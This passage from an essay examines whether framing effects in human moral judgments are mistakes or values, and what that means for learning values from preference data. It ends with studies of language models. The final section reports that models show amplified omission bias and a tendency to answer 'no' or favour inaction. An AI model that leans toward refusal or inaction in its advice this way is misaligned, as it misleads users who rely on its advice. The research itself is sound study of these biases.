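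Bermúdez's main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks this can be rational because people see reasons for or against an act only under some description of it, and someone facing a complicated choice ought to consider it under several descriptions. If those descriptions reveal conflicting reasons, the person's preferences will conflict too.

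Several of the commentaries published with Bermúdez's article accept that there is a conflict but deny that it is between preferences. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, say that he confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon likes one aspect of the sacrifice and hates another, and has to trade them off, as a buyer does with a good car at a bad price. They allow that a frame can change how people perceive an aspect, so the effect can't always be divided neatly into trade-offs.

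Lau reaches a similar conclusion in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* by considering what people mean when they state a preference. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee without contradiction, because they prefer coffee only when other things are equal. Agamemnon's two preferences are of this kind. Each gives him a reason, but neither settles what he prefers all things considered. Invariance applies only to that overall preference, so his two preferences don't violate it.

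This seems right about Agamemnon, who eventually has to decide. Bermúdez can reply that in the hardest cases no wider view takes in both descriptions. But then the person lacks a settled preference rather than having two.

The dispute matters in practice because pooling verdicts across frames is not the same as weighing reasons. Suppose Agamemnon gives obeying Artemis a value of +7, killing his daughter −4 and failing his people 0. Considering both aspects of the sacrifice together, he prefers it by 3 points. Now suppose a questionnaire shows him only one aspect at a time, each equally often, and he answers by the logistic choice rule with β = 1. He picks the sacrifice 99.9% of the time when he reads about the goddess and 1.8% of the time when he reads about his daughter. The pooled share is 50.9%, so a reward model trained without information about the frames would learn a gap of +0.03 and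 represent him as nearly indifferent, despite his clear overall preference. If each frame brings out a real reason, the learner should find out what the reasons are and how much they weigh together.

Some evidence suggests that framing affects people's views about reasons less than their verdicts. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked people whether particular facts counted for or against an act, such as whether an innocent bystander's death counts against pushing him. Changing the order of the cases or putting the participant in the agent's place had little or no effect on the answers. In one experiment, though, only 72% agreed that the death counted against pushing. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some people had taken the question to be whether pushing was wrong overall. When he reran two of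 the experiments with wording that blocked this misreading, agreement rose to about 90%. These results give some support to collecting reasons rather than verdicts, but people who agree that a death counts against an act can still disagree about whether to do it. The question is also so easy that framing has little room to change the answers.

Another commentary extends quasi-cyclical preferences to trolley cases, where people reach the same outcome, one dead and five saved, by morally different acts. The commentary suggests that choices that look illogical in the short run may bring larger social benefits later. However, pushing a man and diverting a trolley are different acts, so judging them differently is not a framing effect under the definition used here. A tester who treated every difference in judgment between cases with equal death tolls as a failure of invariance would be assuming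 that only outcomes matter.

Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks Bermúdez gave up too soon on defending the usual answers to the disease problem. He suggests two moral reasons that might justify them. First, the gamble is fairer because everyone shares the same fate, whereas the sure option leaves some people alive and others dead. Second, choosing the sure option may feel like harming 400 people when it is described in terms of deaths, but like rescuing 200 and allowing the rest to die when it is described in terms of lives saved.

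His own data count against the fairness argument. He and two colleagues showed 164 people all four programmes together and asked how fair each was. People rated the gamble described by lives saved as fairer than either version of the sure option, and fairer than the gamble described by deaths. Those two gambles are the same programme, so the fairness ratings themselves contain a framing effect. Fairness would also favour the gamble under both wordings, which doesn't explain why most people reject it under one of them. When participants were asked whether each programme would harm or kill many people, their answers did not differ significantly between programmes, but they might have answered differently if they had read only one pair.

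### The person has stable intuitions that conflict

Psychologists once grouped framing effects with social priming, in which small cues such as a dirty desk or a hot drink supposedly change people's moral judgments. Framing effects have replicated, but many of the priming results have not. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, concludes that framing effects need an explanation that doesn't assume people's minds are easily manipulated.

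Knobe proposes that people have several intuitions that are each stable but cannot all be true. In the disease problem, he reports having three: the sure option is right in the first wording, the gamble is right in the second, and the right answer cannot differ between them. He has all three at once, even when looking at both versions. He compares this to a visual illusion, which people still see after learning that it is one. Moral luck has the same structure. A reckless driver who hits nobody seems to deserve little blame and one who kills a child seems to deserve a lot, yet it also seems that luck alone can't change how much blame a person deserves.

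If Knobe is right, the answers in each frame are dependable reports of people's intuitions, so it would be a mistake to dismiss one as noise or to average them into an intuition nobody has. A learner would have to record the conflict, including a third intuition that the two answers should match. Ordinary preference data lacks this third intuition because annotators normally see one frame at a time.

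Knobe's explanation fits the disease problem better than it fits moral judgment in general. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, 14% of verdicts reversed even when the frame stayed the same. People with stable intuitions could still reverse their verdicts if they weigh those intuitions differently from one week to the next, but that claim goes beyond Knobe's account and would need its own evidence.

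### Order effects as a test case

An order effect may reflect something a person learned from the earlier case, although it looks like an error because what someone read first does not change how wrong a case is. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two effects that researchers had been calling by one name. In an *updating effect*, people judge a case after seeing different amounts of material. In a *genuine ordering effect*, everyone has seen all the material before answering, and only the order differs.

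Most of the trolley results are updating effects. A person who sees Switch after Push has considered two cases instead of one. Reliable thinkers also change their minds when they get new material, so these results alone don't show unreliability. A genuine ordering effect would be more worrying, but Horne and Livengood find the evidence for those weak. They add that memory, testimony, perception and careful deliberation are also sensitive to order, so rejecting moral intuitions on those grounds would mean rejecting nearly everything people believe.

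In the trolley studies, the shift in philosophers' general principles comes closest to a genuine ordering effect, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about these principles after presenting all the cases. Their second study did not reproduce the shift, so there is little evidence for this more damaging kind of effect.

Order effects could be reasonable updating, but it takes further evidence to show that they are. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell claim that people who see Push first notice that Switch is similar, dislike the inconsistency and revise their view of Switch. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that none of the studies Kumar and Campbell cite tested for this kind of reasoning, and that there are other explanations. People may carry over the causal structure of one case to the next, or update on new evidence more readily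 in one direction than in the other. Rehren and Blunden also point out that seeing Push first moved ratings of Switch by only half a point on a seven-point scale in the 2012 study.

Their objection that the shifts are small applies to the broader claim that such reasoning drives moral progress, but small shifts can still come from reasoning. The later study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found a shift of a full point. Their objection about missing evidence is harder to answer. But even if Kumar and Campbell are wrong, order effects need not be arbitrary, because one rival explanation, uneven updating, is itself a response to evidence.

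The pattern of the shifts doesn't settle whether they are mistakes or reveal a value. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, found that order changes judgments mainly of acts that people normally accept, and mainly when the case just before involved an act they reject. Judgments of Switch therefore move towards judgments of Push more than the reverse. People reasoning for consistency could produce this asymmetry, even though they might be expected to revise each judgment about equally often. They would give up the view that is harder to defend, and most people may be surer about Push.

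A better test would be to ask about the first case again at the end. If people who started with Switch have learned from Push, their second rating of Switch should match that of people who saw Push first, because both groups have then seen the same cases. If the ratings still differ, the order itself is affecting them. In value learning, later judgments deserve more weight if people are learning from the earlier case, because those judgments are better informed. Otherwise, a developer has no reason to prefer either order.

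### Is omission bias a bias?

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Calling it a bias assumes that the two are morally equal, and philosophers have argued about that for decades.

James Rachels gave the best-known argument that doing and allowing harm are morally equal. Smith drowns a relative in the bath to inherit his money. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the relative already drowning, and watches him die. Their motives and the results are the same, so Rachels saw nothing that would make Smith worse. *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo, 2024) notes that people disagree about the pair. Jonathan Bennett, another critic of the distinction, accepts that doing and allowing are different ways of being related to a harm but thinks the difference has no moral weight.

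Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn, Frances Kamm and Fiona Woollard, among others, defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Woollard argues that without it morality would be either far too permissive or far too demanding. People may let strangers die rather than give up all their own projects. If killing were no worse than letting die, either they could also kill to protect those projects, or they would have to sacrifice nearly everything to save lives. Some critics of the distinction accept that morality demands much more than people think.

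Framing research gave the critics another argument, that the moral distinction between killing and failing to rescue might only reflect loss framing. People experience killing as a loss because it takes a life from someone who has one, while failing to rescue someone can look like a missed gain. In prospect theory, losses weigh more than missed gains. Kamm replies that the contrast between losing and not gaining differs from the contrast between harming and not aiding. A man left to drown in a pond loses his life, as he would if someone had pushed him in. And a person who steals a gift before it reaches a stranger does harm, though the stranger only misses a gain.

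Kamm shows that the two contrasts are distinct, but people might still confuse them. A psychologist could say that observers treat the drowning man as already lost, so rescuing him feels like a gain. An experiment could test this by holding the reference point fixed and varying only whether the agent acts.

Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, suggests that the wording of the disease problem changes whether people see the sure option as doing harm or allowing it, and that people take risks to avoid causing deaths. If so, the moral distinction that loss framing was supposed to explain away would itself explain the most famous example of loss framing. Żuradzki's finding that people rated the programmes as about equally harmful counts against this, although his participants saw all four together.

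In her 2024 paper, Colombo takes a middle position. She argues that people call something "doing" when it departs from the normal course of events and "allowing" when it fits in with it. This explains why people often say that a parent who doesn't feed a baby is *harming* the baby, since they expect parents to feed their babies. In ordinary cases, the label goes along with things that do matter, such as whether the agent meant the harm or broke a social norm, so it is a useful quick guide even though it doesn't matter in itself. In unfamiliar cases, people disagree about what is normal, and the label is no longer a reliable guide. A model that learned "acting is worse" from everyday examples would have learned the shortcut without the considerations that make it work, and could apply it in unfamiliar cases where it fails.

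### Telling a mistake from a value

Researchers can put three questions to any shift between frames:

- **Information.** Do the frames tell people the same things? One way to find out is to tell participants that a coin toss chose the wording. If the shift disappears, they had been reading something into the choice of words.
- **Endorsement.** When the person sees both frames together and knows that they are equivalent, does she stand by different verdicts?
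- **Reflection.** Does the shift persist after time, argument and a second look?

The research team described by successes or failures shows why information has to come first. Showing a funder both descriptions side by side can make a sensible inference look like a mistake. The funder will surely give the team one budget, but neither description then hints at what the speaker thinks of the team. If the coin toss also removes the difference, the funder was drawing a sensible inference from the wording. The shift then reflects a belief about the team, not a value that a learner should store.

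These questions only partly settle the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie leave open whether speakers' habits convey anything in risky choices like this one, and the "exactly" experiments rule out only one possible inference. People mostly don't endorse the difference between their answers once they see it. The effect does persist after reflection, even among philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to think about other ways of describing the case. Endorsement is the better guide here, because those philosophers never had to defend giving two answers to one problem. Persistence is also weak evidence of a value, since visual illusions persist too. So at least one of the two usual answers is probably a mistake, but we can't tell from these questions which one it is, or whether a government should take the gamble.

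The questions hardly apply to Smith and Jones, because the two descriptions differ in what the man did. They are not informationally equivalent and were not meant to be. Readers see both cases together, and some firmly endorse a moral difference between them while others firmly deny it. Philosophers have reflected on the example since the 1970s without agreeing. By these criteria, each side's judgment reflects a value. A developer who trains a model to treat Smith and Jones alike, in order to remove omission bias, is siding with Rachels on a question that research on framing cannot settle.

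## Is there a frame-free preference for a learner to recover?

If at least one of the usual answers to the disease problem is a mistake, there must be something that it gets wrong. The obvious candidate is a latent preference that the wording keeps the person from expressing. A value learner that corrects for human error tries to infer this preference. Economists have argued since the early 2000s about whether it exists, because they traditionally measure how well off people are by whether they get what they would choose, and this measure fails when choices depend on the frame.

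### Preference purification

In a typical experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

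Many behavioural economists respond with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*. They treat the inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) identifies this approach in several well-known proposals. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, judge people's choices against those they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Bernheim and Rangel are more cautious. They discard choices people made while their reasoning was impaired, and rank two options only if the remaining choices agree.

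Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker worked out how to purify preferences numerically. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers to estimate how much the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities, then replaces these estimates with neutral values and chooses by the preferences that remain. A developer who fits a model of human bias to preference data and then removes the bias does much the same thing.

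Their standard of correct choice is expected utility theory, the usual theory of rational choice under risk. In the disease problem, the theory requires the same answer under both wordings but doesn't settle which answer, because it lets a person either dislike or like gambling with lives. In the earlier square-root example, someone who always counts lives saved will always prefer the sure option, someone who always counts deaths will always prefer the gamble, and both are consistent. To purify a student's two answers, an economist would have to decide which way of counting is the student's own.

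### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed, though they don't accuse economists of literally believing this. They argue that purification assumes everyone can reach consistent preferences by error-free reasoning, although nobody has described this reasoning or shown that it would produce consistent preferences.

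They illustrate the problem with Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed. Even if Joe had Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published, the display could still affect his choice, because none of these would determine how much weight he should give to pleasure and how much to health.

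Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, customers presumably want to pay less, so anyone who picks a more expensive tariff has made an error. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, however the customer sees them, but no such ranking exists for the mug or the two disease programmes.

Hausman replied that we can identify a purified preference without assuming an inner agent. Suppose someone cares about her health and appearance and deeply regrets her occasional sugar binges. These facts about the actual person are evidence that health matters more to her than sweets, and therefore that she would choose fruit if she reasoned well.

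Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by filling in Joe's story. Joe values his health, but he also values small pleasures, and he thinks there is a time to keep resolutions and a time to be spontaneous. In the cafeteria, he weighs these considerations and picks the cake. Later, in front of the mirror, he weighs them differently and regrets the cake. But if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Hausman's argument works only if Joe reasons correctly at the mirror and incorrectly in the cafeteria, which is what Hausman needed to show.

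The reply is strongest when the regrets are balanced. If Joe nearly always regretted the cake and almost never regretted the fruit, most people would take that as evidence about what he wants, whatever they thought about inner agents. They would still be assuming that regret is a better guide than appetite. That may be sensible for sugar, but the students in the disease experiment had nothing to regret, since no one's life depended on their answers.

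### Tidying up the person's attitudes

In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends purification by using a different definition of rationality. Infante and colleagues have in mind *procedural* rationality, which depends on whether a person reached their attitudes by good reasoning. Beck uses *structural* rationality, which depends only on whether the attitudes fit together. For example, someone who intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit should intend to choose fruit. Purified preferences are then those of an imaginary version of the person whose attitudes fit together but otherwise stay as close as possible to the real ones, so no inner agent needs to produce them.

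There may be several consistent versions of a person's preferences that are equally close to the actual ones. Someone who intends to stay healthy but picks cake could become consistent by giving up either the cake or the goal. Beck accepts this and proposes to break such ties with widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health usually is. He can do this because he treats preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, not as what welfare consists of, so other evidence can count too.

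The disease problem produces the same kind of tie. Someone who prefers the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other can become consistent by changing either answer, and either way only one preference changes. A widely shared belief about whether a government should gamble with 600 lives could break the tie, but there isn't one. Beck's account answers the charge that purification relies on bad psychology, but a learner still can't use it to decide which answer to keep.

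*The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) argues that this problem is common. People often have vague desires, and often haven't settled how to trade one off against another. Someone might waver between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one near nature because nothing in their attitudes makes either flat better for them. Even if rationality requires them to settle on one ranking, Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer that they already have one for an economist to measure.

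This mistake may lead an adviser to correct people who are not acting against their own interests. Whoever decides what those people really prefer is also likely to rely on their own values. Thoma points out, for example, that writers on nudging tend to assume people really prefer the healthier option, and that methods based on prospect theory impose neutrality towards risk. A developer who "debiased" the students' answers by treating the two programmes as equal, because each saves 200 people on average, would be imposing the same neutrality.

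### Four conditions that cannot all hold

A working paper, *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, state the four conditions behind it formally. In their terms, a "context" is any feature of the situation that influences a choice but is irrelevant to the person's welfare, so it includes frames. In plain words, the conditions are:

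1. *Normative individualism.* What is better for a person has to come from their own choices. If they choose A over B in every context, A is better for them. If they never choose A over B in any context, A cannot be better.
2. *Choice context-independence.* The person makes the same choices in every context.
3. *Normative context-independence.* What is better for the person is the same in every context.
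4. *Consumer sovereignty.* In each context, what is better for the person is whatever they choose there.

Choice context-independence is a claim about how people behave, while the other three conditions are about what is good for them. If people did behave this way, the conditions would not conflict. Normative individualism would imply that whatever they always choose is better for them, and the remaining two conditions would follow.

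Framing effects show that people don't always behave this way. Take a student who prefers the sure option when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths. By consumer sovereignty, the sure option is better for the student in one context and the gamble is better in the other. By normative context-independence, the better option must be the same in both. An economist therefore has to give up one of the two conditions. Normative individualism doesn't help, because it says nothing about choices that vary with the context. (The students were choosing for other people, so here "better for the student" really means "better by the student's own values".)

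The "impossibility" argument shows that someone who purifies preferences has already decided, before looking at the data, that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context. It doesn't rule out latent preferences, so "impossibility" overstates it. Even labeling something "context" involves such a decision, because the theorist chooses which influences count as irrelevant. For example, whether an act is described as murdering his daughter is relevant to Agamemnon.

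Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, want to keep normative individualism but weaken consumer sovereignty. They would defer to a person's choice only if the person knows about the irrelevant influences on it. A shopper would fail this condition if they didn't know that a supermarket scents the air to change customers' moods. Knowing about an influence isn't always enough, since an addict may know what is driving a choice and still wish it weren't.

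### Preferences that people construct while answering

Purification assumes that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, based on what the question makes salient. In his road safety example, choosing between the two programmes draws attention to lives, the more important attribute, while filling in a missing figure makes people weigh lives and dollars more evenly. On this view, neither result is a distorted reading of a hidden preference.

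This thesis fits well with another of Infante and colleagues' criticisms. Psychologists can explain why Joe's choice varies by describing how the display directs his attention and how attention affects the weight he gives to taste or health. Calling one distribution of attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to the explanation. Infante and colleagues also point out that people may prefer one option when choosing between two but put a higher price on the other when valuing each separately. Neither method is obviously biased, so it is unclear which would reveal the true preference.

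If the wording of a question distorts a latent preference, a value learner could in principle recover that preference with a better model of the distortion. But if people construct the preference in response to the wording, there is nothing to recover, and the annotation instrument has partly created what it was supposed to measure. A non-attitude is an extreme case of construction, in which the person has no view and answers anyway.

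Yet people don't construct preferences out of nothing. Joe cares about health and pleasure wherever he is, and only the balance between them shifts. Presumably almost everyone would rather save 400 people for certain than 200, whichever wording they read. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest also showed that some verdicts are much more stable than others. People therefore seem to have frame-free preferences about some questions but not others.

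A rough way to tell whether a learner is dealing with a latent preference or a constructed one is to remove sources of error, such as haste or inattention. If wording distorts a latent preference, answers to the two wordings should then converge. If people construct the preference, the gap could remain however carefully they answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told philosophers to reflect, and order effects persisted. This is some evidence against a latent preference in the trolley cases, though the philosophers may not have reflected long enough to uncover one.

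### Why behaviour cannot separate values from biases

Even if latent preferences exist, a learner has to infer them from behaviour, which depends on both what people value and the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including every bias. They prove that for any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the behaviour. More data would not help a learner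 identify the reward function, because this holds even when the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

We can illustrate this with the students' answers. As before, we treat the class as a single noisy chooser with β = 1, but now we let each wording push the choice towards one option. Positive numbers favour the sure option.

| Explanation | True value of sure option minus gamble | Push from lives-saved wording | Push from lives-lost wording |
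|---|---|---|---|
| The sure option is better, and the lives-lost wording misleads people | +0.94 | 0 | −2.21 |
| The gamble is better, and the lives-saved wording misleads people | −1.27 | +2.21 | 0 |
| The description itself matters to people | +0.94 under one description, −1.27 under the other | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations fit the data equally well, since each predicts that 72% of people will choose the sure option under one wording and 22% under the other, but they lead to different recommendations. A system that accepts the explanation in the top row will always recommend the sure option, one that accepts the middle row will always recommend the gamble, and one that accepts the bottom row will follow the user's wording. The top two rows keep normative context-independence, while the bottom row keeps consumer sovereignty.

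Many other explanations fit too. The true value could be +5, with pushes of −4.06 and −6.27. People could even be choosing the opposite of what they value, because the predictions don't change if β is −1 and the signs of all the numbers in the table are reversed. The data don't rule this out, but it is ruled out by something like normative individualism, on which an option can't be better for a person who never chooses it.

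The possible losses are large. *Regret* is how far a system's result falls short of the best it could have achieved, as measured by the person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

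When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that "people want to save lives and are sometimes confused by wording" is more complex than its absurd rivals. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest program that describes them.

Any pair that fits a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, since running the planner on the reward function does just that. This sets a minimum length. Three unhelpful pairs come very close to the minimum because they contain little beyond the behaviour itself:

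- a person who values nothing and just behaves this way
- a person who values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly
- a person who values the reverse of everything they do, and always picks the worst option

A sensible account needs more detail, because it has to specify which choices are errors and how large each error is. People who have just thought about an irrelevant number, for example, will offer more for goods if the number was high, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include thousands of details like this, so a learner that prefers short descriptions will tend to choose one of the three useless pairs. It also can't distinguish the sensible account from its mirror image, which reverses both the planner and the reward function, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program.

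Parts of this argument are less certain than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, a term they don't define precisely. They support with examples, but do not prove, their conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the useless ones. But a defender of simplicity would need to show that the correct account of human error is very short, and nobody has found such an account after decades of research on biases.

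Asking people what they really want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour. To use them, a learner has to assume that people's statements about their values are more reliable than their choices, or at least unreliable in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. People routinely work out what others want and often agree about it, so they must share many of these assumptions. The usual logistic choice rule is also a normative assumption. Under this rule, all errors are random, which is false for framing effects.

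### What an added assumption buys

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out how much can be inferred about people's preferences from a few modest assumptions. Their method applies to choices between two options in two frames. They assume that each person has a preference that doesn't depend on the frame, and that anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers it. They also assume that the frame shifts people's choices in only one direction. In the disease problem, this means nobody would choose the gamble when reading about lives saved but the sure option when reading about deaths.

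These assumptions are enough to divide up the students: 22% would always choose the sure option, 28% would never choose it and 50% follow the wording. Among the consistent half, the share who prefer the sure option is 22/(22 + 28), or 44%. So a slight majority of the consistent students prefer the gamble. (With about 150 students per group, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even the direction of that majority is uncertain.)

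The result depends heavily on the assumption that framing shifts choices in only one direction. If 10% of students reacted to the wordings in the opposite direction, only 12% would always choose the sure option and 18% would always choose the gamble, so the share for the sure option among consistent students would be 40%. If 20% did, that share would be 20%. The original experiment can't exclude these possibilities because each student saw only one wording.

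Even if 44% is correct, it describes only half the class. To extend it to everyone, an analyst must assume something about the preferences of students who follow the wording. The share of the whole class that prefers the sure option could be anywhere from 22%, if all of those students really prefer the gamble, to 72%, if they all really prefer the sure option. It is 44% only if both halves of the class prefer the sure option at the same rate.

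There is no reason to think the students who answer consistently represent the rest of the class. A student with a principled objection to gambling with lives may resist the wording, while one with a milder preference for certainty may not. The consistent students would then be a biased sample. Pooling the data doesn't avoid the problem. An even mix of the two wordings puts the share choosing the sure option at 47%, but treating that as the class's preference assumes that exactly half of the students who follow the wording prefer the sure option.

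Goldin and Reck recommend studying how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. Suppose a clearer version of the task raised the share of consistent students from 50% to 80%, and 55% of the consistent students chose the sure option. Those choosing it consistently would make up 44% of the class, up from 22%. So 22 of the 30 percentage points of newly consistent students, or about 73%, would prefer the sure option. The 44% preference rate among the originally consistent students would have been a poor guide to the others.

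But this calculation assumes that the clearer task revealed what these students already preferred. If Slovic is right, the explanation may have helped them form a preference, and a different explanation might have led to a different one. No method of this kind can test whether the latent preference exists, because it assumes that it does.

### Would reflection settle it?

Another approach is to aim for *idealised preferences*, meaning what a person would judge if they were fully informed and had thought carefully. The philosopher Peter Railton defended a version of this idea as an account of what is good for a person. The approach is attractive for value learning because it respects people's own standards without treating every hasty answer as final. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends such theories against objections including the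 inner rational agent objection.

Information clearly helps with some framing effects. A student who hadn't realised that saving 200 out of 600 people leaves 400 dead can learn this and answer again. Information helps less when someone already knows all the relevant facts, as Joe does about cake, but is unsure how to weigh them.

Reflection also has to start somewhere and take arguments in some order. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also describe a study in which Slovic and Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about gambles, and people disagreed about which answer was rational. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers, some people reversed their earlier view of what was rational. These people were reflecting, as the theory of idealised preferences recommends, but their conclusions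 depended partly on which argument they heard.

Infante and colleagues consider the proposal that people decide for themselves which of their states of mind to trust. They object that if Joe's view of what matters depends on the context, his idea of his true self probably does too. He may identify with the disciplined Joe when he is in front of the mirror and with the spontaneous Joe when he is on holiday.

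Idealised preferences can still be useful. Some judgments may stay the same whatever order a person considers the arguments in, and a learner could treat those as frame-free for practical purposes. For the disease problem, a researcher could show people both wordings, explain that the programmes are identical, and vary which wording comes first and which arguments they hear. If most people reached the same verdict under all these variations, there would be much more reason to treat that verdict as their preference than the +0.94 or the −1.27. If their verdicts still depended on the order or the arguments, the most a learner could justifiably record is a range that includes zero, which doesn't rank the two programmes.

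## Do language models show the framing effects people show, and where do theirs come from?

A model trained on people's judgments could have the same framing effects as people, stronger ones, or some that people don't have. To find out which, researchers need to give people and models the same cases in the same frames. The most useful comparison of this kind is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). It found that models show one bias more strongly than people do, and another that people barely show.

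### The same dilemmas for people and models

Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, 13 were moral dilemmas that set the benefits of an option against a moral rule, such as whether to permit assisted dying or expose wrongdoing at work. The other nine were collective action problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The researchers asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

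In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. They usually endorsed doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so rule-following alone doesn't explain the bias. Philosophers disagree about whether omission bias is an error, but a model with a stronger bias than the public doesn't reproduce the public's view.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, but mainly when altruism required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps a lot of people. In questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

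The second study, with 474 new participants, tested whether the wording of the question mattered. 404 Media illustrates the result with a person who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The person could ask a chatbot "Do I leave the meeting to help?" or "Do I stay in the meeting rather than help?" A "no" to the first question means they should stay, while a "no" to the second means they should help. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both wordings, so their advice depended on how the user asked.

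Asking both whether to leave and whether to stay separates a preference for the word "no" from omission bias, which is a preference for inaction. Omission bias would produce "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying, raising the share of answers that favor staying in both wordings. A preference for "no" would raise that share when the question is about leaving and lower it when the question is about staying.

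The third study compared the models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. If opinion on the roommate's problem were otherwise evenly split, a gap of 4.6 points would mean that 48% favoured helping under one wording and 52% under the other. A gap of 33.7 points would mean 33% and 67%, so the wording would change the advice in at least a third of cases.

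The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4o was an exception to this tendency. The preprint's human participants, 490 of them in the second study, were members of the public rather than the annotators who helped train these models. The comparison therefore shows that the models differ from people in general, but it doesn't show that they differ from their own annotators.

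We can't tell from these studies whether models respond as people do when outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost, or when the order of cases changes. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, cite Binz and Schulz, who found human-like framing effects in GPT-3, a much older model. Some results that sound relevant are not about framing as defined here. *A moral Turing test* collected answers from 30 people and two early GPT-3.5 models to dilemmas including Trolley and Footbridge, and reports that the models replicated "the moral framing effect". But those two dilemmas involve different acts, so a model that judges them differently may just be responding to the facts.

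### Labels that reverse a model's apparent values

The answer format in a test of a model's values can determine the result. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran an experiment by Takemoto based on the Moral Machine. In each scenario, a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Takemoto had labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" and used the answers to estimate preferences on nine dimensions, such as saving the young over the old or many people over few.

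Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 50,000 scenarios. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. The model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its estimated preferences reversed.

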